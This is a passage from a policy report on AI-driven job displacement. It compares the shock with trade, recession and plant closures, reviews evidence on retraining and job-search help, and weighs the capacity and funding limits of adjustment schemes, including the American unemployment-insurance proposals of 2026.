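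Earlier technologies often did the opposite, helping new entrants to an occupation more than the people already in it. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, describes research on American earnings between 1980 and 2010. When a technology complemented an occupation, demand for its workers rose and new entrants earned more, but existing workers lost a little on average because some lacked the new skills. Older workers and those paid more than others in their occupation lost the most. Adjustment schemes suit that pattern because the workers who lose already have an employer and often a union.

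In American payroll data, experienced workers are gaining in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Young workers are losing in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures. If AI gets better at work that requires tacit knowledge, experienced workers could lose their advantage.

### Trade, recession, closure and AI

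Studies of adjustment schemes mostly cover three kinds of shock. The table compares those shocks with AI displacement and with the slow occupational decline that Edin and colleagues studied in Sweden.

| Shock | Speed | Occupations affected | Where | Does the work return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import competition | Several years | Mainly factory jobs | Factory towns | Rarely |
| Recession | Months | Most, but unevenly | Whole countries | Mostly, though often at another employer |
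| Plant closure | Weeks or months | Everyone at one site | One town | Not at that site, but other employers may want the same skills |
| Slow occupational decline | Decades | Some, in many industries | Spread out | No |
| AI up to late 2026 | Years | Many, mostly in offices | Spread out | Unknown, but probably not in the same form |

AI has so far cut jobs faster than slow occupational decline, but much more slowly than a workplace closure. Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had shrunk by at least a quarter over the three decades from the mid-1980s, or about 1 per cent a year. Call centres are shrinking about twice as fast, and young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 3 per cent a year. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost more during recessions, so if AI cuts jobs during a slump, the losses would probably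 be larger than either would cause alone.

Laid-off workers usually look first for jobs that need similar skills, but AI can expose several of those jobs at once. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) models 306 American occupations, ranked by their cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. In the model, workers move less easily between occupations whose skills differ more. Suppose a claims clerk could easily become a payroll clerk or a secretary. A shock to claims work alone would be manageable, but AI exposes all three jobs. The nearest safe job may then need quite different skills, which would mean a larger pay cut or a longer course.

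Exposure to AI does not necessarily reduce employment, however. Papanikolaou argues that the effect depends on whether AI affects all of an occupation's tasks or only a few. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did, and the jobs disappeared. Software that files an economist's expenses frees time for other work and may increase demand for economists.

The January 2026 version of Manning and Aguirre's study estimated that the share of workers both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs averaged 3.9 per cent across 927 American towns and cities. The share was between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent in nine tenths of them. None of the places in that range depends on these workers' jobs the way mining districts and steel towns depended on a single industry. The highest shares were in university towns and state capitals, where public institutions employ many clerks.

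If AI job losses were spread evenly across places, most workers would have other local employers, which the British miners lacked, and an area would be less likely to lose its shops and tax base along with its main industry. But workers would gain less by moving. In the study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, people who moved accounted for most of the earnings gain, and their gains depended on other places having jobs.

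Short-time work helps when an employer will need the same work again. After automation, the employer might need more staff but for different tasks, so employment in the occupation could recover without the old workers returning to it. Employment agencies and works councils can't easily foresee this, because orders and headcount may both look healthy.

A fifth difference is union membership. The Austrian steelworkers, the dockworkers and Volkswagen's staff could all negotiate through unions. In a 2024 study of more than 1,000 American occupations, Brookings researchers found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to belong to a union. At least in the United States, the workers most likely to need a negotiated scheme are therefore the least able to get one.

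### Who could move to other work

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well people in each occupation would cope if they lost their jobs. Their index gives equal weight to four things:

- savings that people could spend quickly, after debts
- how well their skills fit other occupations, with more weight on those that forecasters expect to grow
- how many jobs there are near where they live
- the share who are 55 or older, which lowers the score

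The figures below come from the January version. The second column is the share of tasks exposed to AI, and the third ranks occupations by their workers' ability to adapt, from 0 (least able) to 100 (most able).

| Occupation | Exposure | Ability to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
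| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

Highly exposed workers are on average better able to adapt than other workers. In the published version, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million most exposed workers were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt, and 3.3 million were in highly exposed occupations with low ability to adapt. The January version put that group at 6.1 million. The estimate almost halved when the sample changed from 356 occupations to 300, so the ranking of occupations is more useful than the total.

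People with high scores can still lose a lot of pay. Savings let them search for work longer, but the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find little effect on pay in the new job. The findings on education are mixed. One study found that pay fell by 20 per cent after displacement for graduates and 3 per cent for people who had not finished high school. A Swedish study instead found smaller losses among the better educated. An analyst earning $120,000 may avoid hardship but still lose more money than a clerk.

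The index also relies on evidence from ordinary times. If many clerks moved into childcare, which has little exposure to AI, pay there could fall. If AI made the same skills redundant across many occupations, being able to use them in several jobs would no longer help.

### Retraining people from exposed jobs

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, provide the most direct evidence on training. They used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main American job-training programme, and its predecessor. They matched each of about 108,000 trainees to a similar person from the same broad occupation who left the programme in the same year and had received only job-search help.

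Over the three quarters after the course, trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470, or 14 per cent, more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. Exposed trainees who aimed for an AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than those who took more general training. In the revised version, which adds data from 2024, the quarterly gain for people from exposed occupations rises from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute most of the rise to moves into less exposed work.

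These results are surprisingly good for a programme that has often disappointed, but there are reasons for caution. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may pick people they expect to succeed. Only 22 per cent of training records had complete occupation codes. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter, although adding the others hardly changed the result. Three quarters is also too short a period to see whether the gain fades, as it did for trade-displaced workers.

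The large gains from training came when employers were short of staff, which is the most important limit on applying these results to AI displacement. Employers may have hired trainees they would normally have turned down. A wave of AI layoffs would reduce vacancies, and these results suggest that training would then help less.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same programme. They compared how routine people's work was before and after 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Of the people with usable records, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA helps vulnerable people recover some pay but rarely moves them to work that is harder to automate.

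The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 per cent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data got any training, so their averages mostly describe people who received advice and job-search help. Hyman and colleagues studied the trainees, few of whom stayed in the same detailed occupation. The two studies also measure different threats. As Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge, a factory worker who becomes an office clerk may move to less routine work but be more exposed to AI. Their study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what effect WIOA had on participants.

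### Training for a moving target

Trainees in the Austrian Steel Foundation stayed for about 18 months on average. Someone who starts a course of that length in January 2027 will finish in mid-2028, by which time AI may have changed the occupation they trained for.

Suppose the worker in the earlier examples could take a $40,000 job now and has 20 years of work left after training. An 18-month course leads to a job paying $50,000 but costs $60,000 in lost pay. A three-month course leads to $45,000 and costs $10,000. Each year there is a chance δ that AI removes the advantage of the new occupation and pay falls back to $40,000. The expected gain is:

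gain = G × (1 − δ)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − δ)²⁰] / δ − C

G is the yearly pay rise, m is the length of the course in years and C is the lost pay. With no risk, the gain is 20G − C. The figures exclude fees, benefits and discounting.

| Yearly risk to the new occupation | Gain from the 18-month course | Gain from the three-month course |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| 5% | $59,000 | $53,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $33,000 |
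| 15% | −$10,000 | $21,000 |
| 20% | −$25,000 | $13,000 |

The long course is better only if the yearly risk is below about 6 per cent, and it starts to lose money somewhere between 10 and 15 per cent. Nobody can measure this risk for a particular occupation today. The calculation also treats the $40,000 job as safe. If AI threatened that job too, training for something safer would look better.

The Swedish evidence fits the top rows of the table. Over several decades, most workers left declining occupations with modest losses, and retraining accounted for just under a tenth of the employment they lost. They could usually see which occupations were growing, and those occupations still existed by the time they moved into them.

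Choosing occupations that rely on tacit knowledge might reduce the risk, but courses cannot easily teach tacit knowledge. They mostly teach codified knowledge, which AI seems to reproduce best. A 45-year-old who has just qualified as a bookkeeper or programmer must also compete for the entry-level jobs that may be disappearing. Employers might value that person's general work experience more than a 22-year-old's, but none of these studies tests this.

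On-the-job training should suit AI displacement better, because an employer who has already hired a trainee can change what the trainee learns. Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among people in employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, though those people may have been the strongest candidates to begin with. Apprenticeships made up only 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24.

### How fast could it happen?

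Forecasters differ enormously about the next few years. At the fast end, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies using their own systems to speed up AI research, and AI overtaking human experts within a few years. The group presented this as plausible, not certain.

If that happened, an 18-month course starting in January 2027 could end after AI had overtaken experts in the field. French workforce plans would be out of date almost immediately. Employers would still need time to reorganise, and physical work might last longer, but people choosing an occupation to train for would mostly be guessing.

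Governments would also have little time to build new schemes. Sweden's study grant was still spending well under its budget four years after it started. On this forecast, most of the useful help would have to come from existing schemes that don't depend on predicting which jobs will last, such as notice and income support.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but that this will take decades because people and organisations adopt a technology more slowly than its abilities improve. They also warn that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work.

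On that view, the Swedish occupations are a better guide than a plant closure. A scheme that needs a year or two can work, because firms would have time to move staff and the occupation a worker trained for would probably still be hiring when the course ended. The main losers would be the lowest-paid workers, as in Sweden, and young people who can't get a first job. Governments could use the time to create training places and apprenticeships, which would take too long to set up under the faster forecast.

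Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is closer to the fast end. According to Brookings, he expects AI to disrupt "most existing jobs" within a few years. He knows the technology well, but his company gains when customers believe AI is powerful. So far the employment data fit the slower view better, but they would look much the same early in either scenario, and the Danish estimates describe tools from 2023 and 2024.

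A scheme can divide training into stages of a few months, each ending in a certificate that employers recognise, so that workers can stop if the occupation they are training for stops hiring. A worker who stopped after the first stage would lose three months of pay instead of eighteen. This wouldn't work for nursing or electrical work, where a licence requires the whole course, but AI also seems less likely to take over those jobs during the training.

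## What happens when many people need the schemes at once

Apart from short-time work, most of the schemes in the earlier sections helped only a small share of jobseekers. A coach in Sweden or a course in Austria could get one person a job sooner without much affecting anyone else's chances. A national programme for people displaced by AI might help enough people to affect other jobseekers' chances, and it would need more trainers, officials and money than any of these schemes had.

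### Helping one jobseeker at another's expense

Crowding out happens when a helped worker takes a vacancy that an unhelped worker would otherwise have filled. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers have 40 vacancies, all of which they will fill. A scheme coaches 50 of the jobseekers, and 25 of them get jobs. The other 50 people get the remaining 15. A researcher comparing the two groups would find 50 per cent in work against 30 per cent, and would credit the coaching with raising employment by 20 percentage points. But 40 people have jobs, the same number as without the scheme. If the scheme coached all 100, each would have a 40 per cent chance of a job, the same as with no coaching.

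Real labour markets are less rigid. Some vacancies stay empty because nobody suitable applies, and a coach who finds the right person for one of them raises total employment. To measure how much of a scheme's effect is crowding out, researchers have to compare whole labour markets with and without the scheme.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this in France. The labour ministry was paying private agencies to coach graduates under 30 who had gone at least six months without stable work. Each caseworker had about 30 clients instead of the usual 120. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per client, paid in three equal parts when the person signed up, when the agency placed them in a job of at least six months, and when they were still in that job six months later.

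The researchers sorted 235 local employment-office areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they drew lots to decide whether the agencies in an area would offer coaching to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible jobseekers. A second lottery picked the individuals. Nearly 30,000 people took part between 2007 and 2010. The results below are for eight months after the offer and come from J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to.

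| Who is compared | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People offered coaching and people in the same area who were not | +2.5 points |
| People not offered coaching, in areas with the scheme and areas without | −2.1 points |
| People offered coaching and people in areas without the scheme | About +0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

In an area with 1,000 jobseekers where agencies offered coaching to half, an ordinary trial comparing the two halves would have suggested that the scheme put 12 or 13 more people in long-term jobs. Compared with areas without the scheme, about two more of the jobseekers offered coaching had long-term jobs, and about ten fewer of the others did. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the scheme reduced employment, but Crépon and colleagues concluded that it had very little net benefit. After a year, jobseekers offered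 coaching no longer had an advantage even over those in the same area who weren't.

The harm to others was greatest where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the scheme. In early estimates from a 2012 presentation by Crepon and colleagues, the scheme's presence lowered men's chance of a stable job by 5.5 points in areas with weak economies and by 1.7 points in areas with strong ones, though the smaller effect could be chance. Men who took part also gained more in weak areas, so judging the scheme only by its participants would favour expanding it where it hurt other people most.

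This makes sense if an employer in a slump has dozens of applicants for each post, because the employer will fill the post anyway and coaching changes only who gets it.

The trial covered graduates competing largely with one another for first jobs, and measured effects over months. With more time, employers might create extra jobs if good applicants became easier to find. A laid-off machinist of 50 competes with a more varied group, so any crowding out would be spread more thinly and harder to detect, but not necessarily smaller. The graduates do resemble the people who seem to be losing most from AI so far, who are young and struggling to get hired.

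Most studies in the earlier sections could not detect crowding out. Hyman's comparison of approved and rejected petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a good measure of how approval affected the approved workers, but it leaves out anyone who lost a vacancy to them. Retraining should cause less crowding out than coaching if it prepares people for jobs that employers can't fill, but this depends on the size of the programme. If employers are short of 50,000 electricians and the government trains 200,000, most of the trainees will compete with each other for those jobs.

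### When layoffs spread to other employers

A large layoff also leads to job losses at other firms. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) compared German regions where a plant had cut its workforce sharply with regions that had a similar mix of industries. A 2017 draft by Gathmann and colleagues defined a mass layoff as a cut of at least 500 jobs. The plants had 8,123 workers on average and paid 27 per cent more than the typical local plant.

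The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 per cent of employment in the district. Four years later the district had lost more than 3,000 jobs, or 3.7 per cent. Other firms, which had not announced layoffs, accounted for about 35 per cent of that loss, or nearly 70 jobs for every 100 in the original layoff. The plant itself presumably made further cuts.

The other firms did not begin to shrink until a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff caused their losses, not an industry-wide slump. The losses were largest among firms in the same broad industry as the plant. Gathmann and colleagues think firms became less productive when they had fewer suppliers, customers and skilled workers nearby. Lower spending in local shops seems to have mattered less.

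Workers fared better than the places where they worked. Among everyone employed in the region at the time, the employment rate was only 0.8 percentage points lower four years later. Workers under 50 lost almost no employment, because they moved to jobs in other regions. Those over 50 rarely moved, and their employment rate fell by 3.4 percentage points.

A social plan or a no-layoff agreement covers only the plant's own staff, so it doesn't help the 70 people elsewhere. From 2002, TAA did cover workers at some suppliers and customers. The younger workers escaped only because other regions had jobs, which might not be true if AI cut office jobs everywhere at once.

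AI layoffs could spill over less than these did. Many of the German plants were in trouble because of mismanagement or were moving work abroad. A company that replaces staff with AI may be thriving and keep buying from the same suppliers, although its former staff will have less to spend.

### Losing a job when few employers are hiring

Finland's unemployment rate rose from about 3 to 16 per cent in three years at the start of the 1990s. Banks had lent too freely, defending a fixed exchange rate kept interest rates high, and trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. Verho (2017), in *Economic crises and unemployment persistence*, followed 9,263 workers who lost steady jobs when their plants closed between 1991 and 1993.

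More than 90 per cent of the workers whose plants closed became unemployed. Their employment and earnings at first fell by at least 58 per cent relative to similar workers whose plants had not closed. That is about three times the first-year loss in Denmark or Sweden in Bertheau and colleagues' comparison. After six years they were still earning 15 to 23 per cent less. Women eventually caught up, but 14 to 16 years after the closures men were still earning 5 to 8 per cent less.

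Even these figures greatly understate what displaced workers lost relative to a normal economy, because the comparison workers lived through the same recession and many later lost their own jobs. About 64 per cent of all the workers in Verho's data were unemployed at least once during those years.

Verho also cites a study by Korkeamäki and Kyyrä that compared Finns who lost their jobs in 1992, during the recession, with those who lost theirs in 1997, during the recovery. Seven years later, the median man in the first group had lost 15 per cent of his earnings, while the median man in the second had lost roughly nothing. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that there were more vacancies in 1997, which would also have made notice, coaching and a good course more useful.

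Unemployment benefit, however, worked well in the recession. It replaced about 55 per cent of pay for a worker on a median income, for up to 500 working days. The displaced workers' taxable income, which includes benefits, was at first only about 23 per cent lower than the comparison group's, in an estimate that pools the three years of closures. People over 53 could draw the benefit until they retired, which protected their income but gave them little reason to look for work.

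### How many training places

The number of training places a programme needs at any time is:

places = people starting each year × length of the course in years

Suppose employers displace 2 million Americans a year, and half of them train for 18 months. One million people would start training each year, so the programme would need 1.5 million places. In the mid-2000s, no more than 50,000 people a year entered training under TAA. With courses of the same length, TAA would have needed at most 75,000 places, a twentieth as many.

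| Displaced each year | Share who train | Places for 3-month courses | Places for 18-month courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 12%, as in Austria | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| 2 million | 50% | 250,000 | 1.5 million |
| 5 million | 50% | 625,000 | 3.75 million |

If one trainer can teach 15 people, the largest size of the Austrian orientation groups, 1.5 million places require 100,000 trainers at once. Many of the best candidates already work in the occupations that are short of staff. A college that hires an electrician from a building site to teach adds to the shortage until the first class graduates.

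When places run out, applicants have to wait. With 300,000 places and 18-month courses, 200,000 people can start each year, so 800,000 of the million applicants would join a queue in the first year. Cutting the course to three months would let 1.2 million start each year. Short courses or short stages therefore help with both capacity and the risk that AI overtakes the new occupation.

Colleges may also hesitate to expand, because a college that hired permanent staff for a two-year surge of layoffs could have empty classrooms in the fourth year.

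At TAA's median costs of $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 for income support, 1.5 million places would cost about $34 billion a year, far more than the $2 billion estimate for national wage insurance. A rich country could afford that, but no amount of money would let it hire and train 100,000 instructors in a few months.

### What the remaining workers would have to pay

In Austria the steelworkers who stayed paid a levy of at most 0.75 per cent of their wages towards training those who left. If a levy had to cover the whole cost, the rate would be:

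levy = d × t × c / (1 − d)

d is the share of the workforce displaced in a year, t is the share of those people who train, and c is the cost per trainee, measured in years of average pay. The levy falls on the remaining 1 − d of the original workforce. The last column shows the levy for a worker earning $50,000.

| Displaced in a year (d) | Take-up (t) | Cost in years of pay (c) | Levy | Yearly cost |
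|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 1 | 0.12% | $60 |
| 5% | 12% | 1 | 0.63% | $320 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 | 2.6% | $1,300 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 5.6% | $2,800 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.26% | $130 |

The first row resembles a quiet year with Austrian take-up, and nobody would notice the deduction. In the third row the levy is more than 20 times as high, close to a full year's pay rise, and the people paying it may be worried about their own jobs. The more people a scheme attracts, the harder it is to fund this way. The last row replaces the course with a $2,500 coach. Even with 5 per cent of staff displaced and all of them using the coach, the levy is close to the 0.3 per cent that Swedish employers already pay.

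Sharing the cost among many firms keeps the levy low because they rarely cut jobs at the same time. The 2 million displaced workers in the earlier calculation would be a little over 1 per cent of the American labour force, so a national levy of about 0.6 per cent would pay for half of them to train, at a year's pay each. A single firm that displaced 10 per cent of its staff would need a levy nine times as high. But a fund for one sector offers much less protection if AI displaces workers across the whole sector at once. Under the faster forecasts of AI progress, d could rise well above the values in the table.

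### What should trigger the help

A scheme needs a rule for when help begins. The four main triggers are an official finding of what caused the job loss, a workplace agreement, any layoff, and a rise in the unemployment rate.

| Trigger | Speed | Who gets help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of cause, as in TAA | Slow; a petition, then typically up to 60 days for a decision | Approved groups only | Low in total, but each case needs an investigator |
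| Agreement, as in Austria or Sweden | Fast; can begin before the last day | Workers at employers that have signed | Mostly on firms and their staff |
| Any layoff, as in unemployment insurance | Fast, if the offices can cope | Most employees, but few self-employed people or new entrants | High, and it rises with every layoff |
| Unemployment rate | Automatic, but only after joblessness has spread | Everyone drawing the benefit in the area | Nothing in good years, very high in bad ones |

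With an agreement, no one has to prove that AI caused a layoff. The Austrian steelworkers qualified by losing a job at a member firm, whatever the reason.

The unemployment rate is easy to measure but reacts late. A draft American bill would allow up to 52 weeks of benefit once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. If Finland's rate had risen steadily from 3.2 to 16.6 per cent over its three years of recession, it would have taken about 14 months to reach 8.5 per cent. People laid off at the start would have used up an ordinary 26 weeks of benefit long before then.

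The rate also barely changes when job losses are confined to a single occupation. The United States has about 53,000 interpreters and translators in a labour force of roughly 170 million. If all of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 0.03 percentage points. If a third of the country's 2.5 million office clerks became unemployed, it would rise by only half a percentage point. An unemployment trigger is a sensible way to lengthen benefits in a general slump, but it can't be the only trigger.

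### Targeted or universal help

The main argument for reserving help for people displaced by AI is that a government can then do more for each of them. Ten billion dollars would give $5,000 to each of 2 million displaced workers. Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributed 21 per cent of the job cuts announced in 2026 to AI. If the same share of the 2 million had lost their jobs to AI, the money would give each of those 420,000 people almost $24,000, enough for a substantial training course. They may also need more help, because it is harder to find another job in an occupation that AI has shrunk.

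Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. If $24,000 depended on what an employer wrote on a form as the reason for a job loss, workers would press employers to write "AI", and employers would have little incentive to refuse. Officials would then have to check the stated reasons. A worker whose employer had gone out of business might get nothing because nobody was left to fill in the form.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026 by a think tank close to the unions, recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone. It lists the weaknesses of a separate AI programme, including the difficulty of setting eligibility rules, the resources it would need and the risk that Congress would not renew it. TAA had all of these problems. Universal help can also start on the day someone files a claim, and losing $75,000 leaves a person equally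 badly off whether AI or a supplier's bankruptcy caused the loss.

Most recipients of universal help would have coped with less. About two thirds of long-serving American workers displaced in 2023–2025, for example, had work again by January 2026. Spreading money evenly leaves too little for those facing the largest losses.

One option is to base help on the size of each worker's loss. Payroll records show how long someone had the job and how much less the next one pays, so officials could measure the loss without judging whether AI caused it. Wage insurance already pays more to people who take larger pay cuts. Leibenluft proposes another compromise, which is to give automatic extra help to people in high-risk occupations. This would be quick, but officials would need to keep the list of occupations up to date.

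### The American proposals of 2026

Many recent bills in Congress responding to AI would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act instead starts with unemployment insurance and adds a targeted layer on top. Wyden released it on 23 October 2026 with three fellow Democrats, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer.

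States currently set most of the rules, so benefits vary widely. The U.S. Senate draft would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028. The weekly payment would have to be at least 75 per cent of a worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter. States could cap the payment, but at no less than two thirds of the state's average wage. The draft would also abolish the unpaid first week that some states impose, and have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits.

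The worker on $50,000 would receive about $720 a week if the state's average pay was above roughly $56,000 a year. Over six months out of work, that comes to $18,750, which is three quarters of the missing pay and a quarter of the $75,000 loss. The benefit would not make up for the lower pay afterwards, and a larger benefit may lead some people to search for work for longer.

The targeted layer is a programme of "transition wages" for people displaced by AI who retrain. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that the programme could provide up to 26 more weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call account that income support could last up to two years. Under the shorter limit, someone who also had 26 weeks of ordinary benefit would run out of support six months before the end of an 18-month course. The bill would also create a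 tuition pilot and a jobseeker's allowance for people outside unemployment insurance, such as gig workers.

Wyden proposes funding worker assistance with a separate tax on data-centre operators and an end to some of their tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's rival bill would tax large technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund", as supporters explain in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Unlike a levy on wages, which raises less as jobs disappear, these taxes should raise more as the AI industry grows. But revenue could still fail to match need in a given year, since the number of data centres isn't tied to the number of layoffs.

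Neither bill has become law. In late October, Blake described Wyden's as a draft that was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Its predecessor, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), went to the same committee in July 2025 and has not passed. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

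Like Wyden's plan, the Economic Policy Institute's would raise benefits, pay them for longer and widen eligibility. It would also change employers' incentives. American employers usually pay more tax when more of their former staff claim benefits, which discourages layoffs but gives them a reason to contest claims.

Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, written for the research group Equitable Growth, argues that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. The two positions are compatible, because unemployment insurance can pay people while they look for work but can't create vacancies. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the speed of AI displacement does not justify waiting. That is easier to defend for measures that would help in any recession,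 such as better benefits, than for creating 1.5 million training places that may go unused.

### What gives out first

Each mechanism depends on something that becomes scarce when layoffs multiply. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above and in earlier sections, because hardly any of the schemes has faced so many layoffs at once.

| Mechanism | What gives out first | Why |
|---|---|---|
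| Negotiated workforce planning | Vacancies inside the firm | People in shrinking jobs need growing ones to move to |
| No-layoff agreements | The employer's survival | The firm pays for work it doesn't need |
| Advance notice | Vacancies | People have time to apply, but fewer places to apply to |
| Short-time work | Money | Subsidies continue for jobs that won't return |
| Job-search help | Vacancies, then coaches | Clients compete for the same posts |
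| Training under a closure agreement | The employer's survival | A bankrupt firm has no staff left to pay a levy |
| Public retraining | Trainers | Colleges can't expand as fast as layoffs |
| Wage insurance | Vacancies | It pays only people who find work |
| Unemployment insurance | Administrators | Claims arrive all at once |

Short-time work can expand quickly because employers calculate the benefit themselves and claim it back, but its cost grows just as quickly. At the €600 a month in the earlier German example, 5 million people on half hours would cost €3 billion a month. A government can afford that for a short time in the hope of a recovery, but not for years while AI takes over the work.

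Wage insurance has the opposite problem because it pays only people who find new jobs. If few do, the scheme stays within its budget but fails most of the people it was meant to help.

In 2020, unemployment insurance came under the heaviest load of any American scheme. State systems "routinely struggled to keep up", Wyden said in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Release Framework of Unemployment Insurance Program Improvements* (2024). Congress had quickly voted for extra money, but the money still had to reach people through those systems. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, acknowledges that the emergency programmes left the underlying problems unfixed. A state can replace its computers and train staff at modest cost before a surge, but during one, new staff need training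 from the same experienced colleagues who are trying to clear the backlog.

A scheme funded by many firms can survive the failure of one. Sweden's blue-collar fund, TSL, still pays for coaches when an employer goes bankrupt, because other firms contribute. The white-collar council, TRR, is similarly protected if one member fails. But its members employ the office workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, so widespread displacement could raise its costs and reduce its income in the same year.
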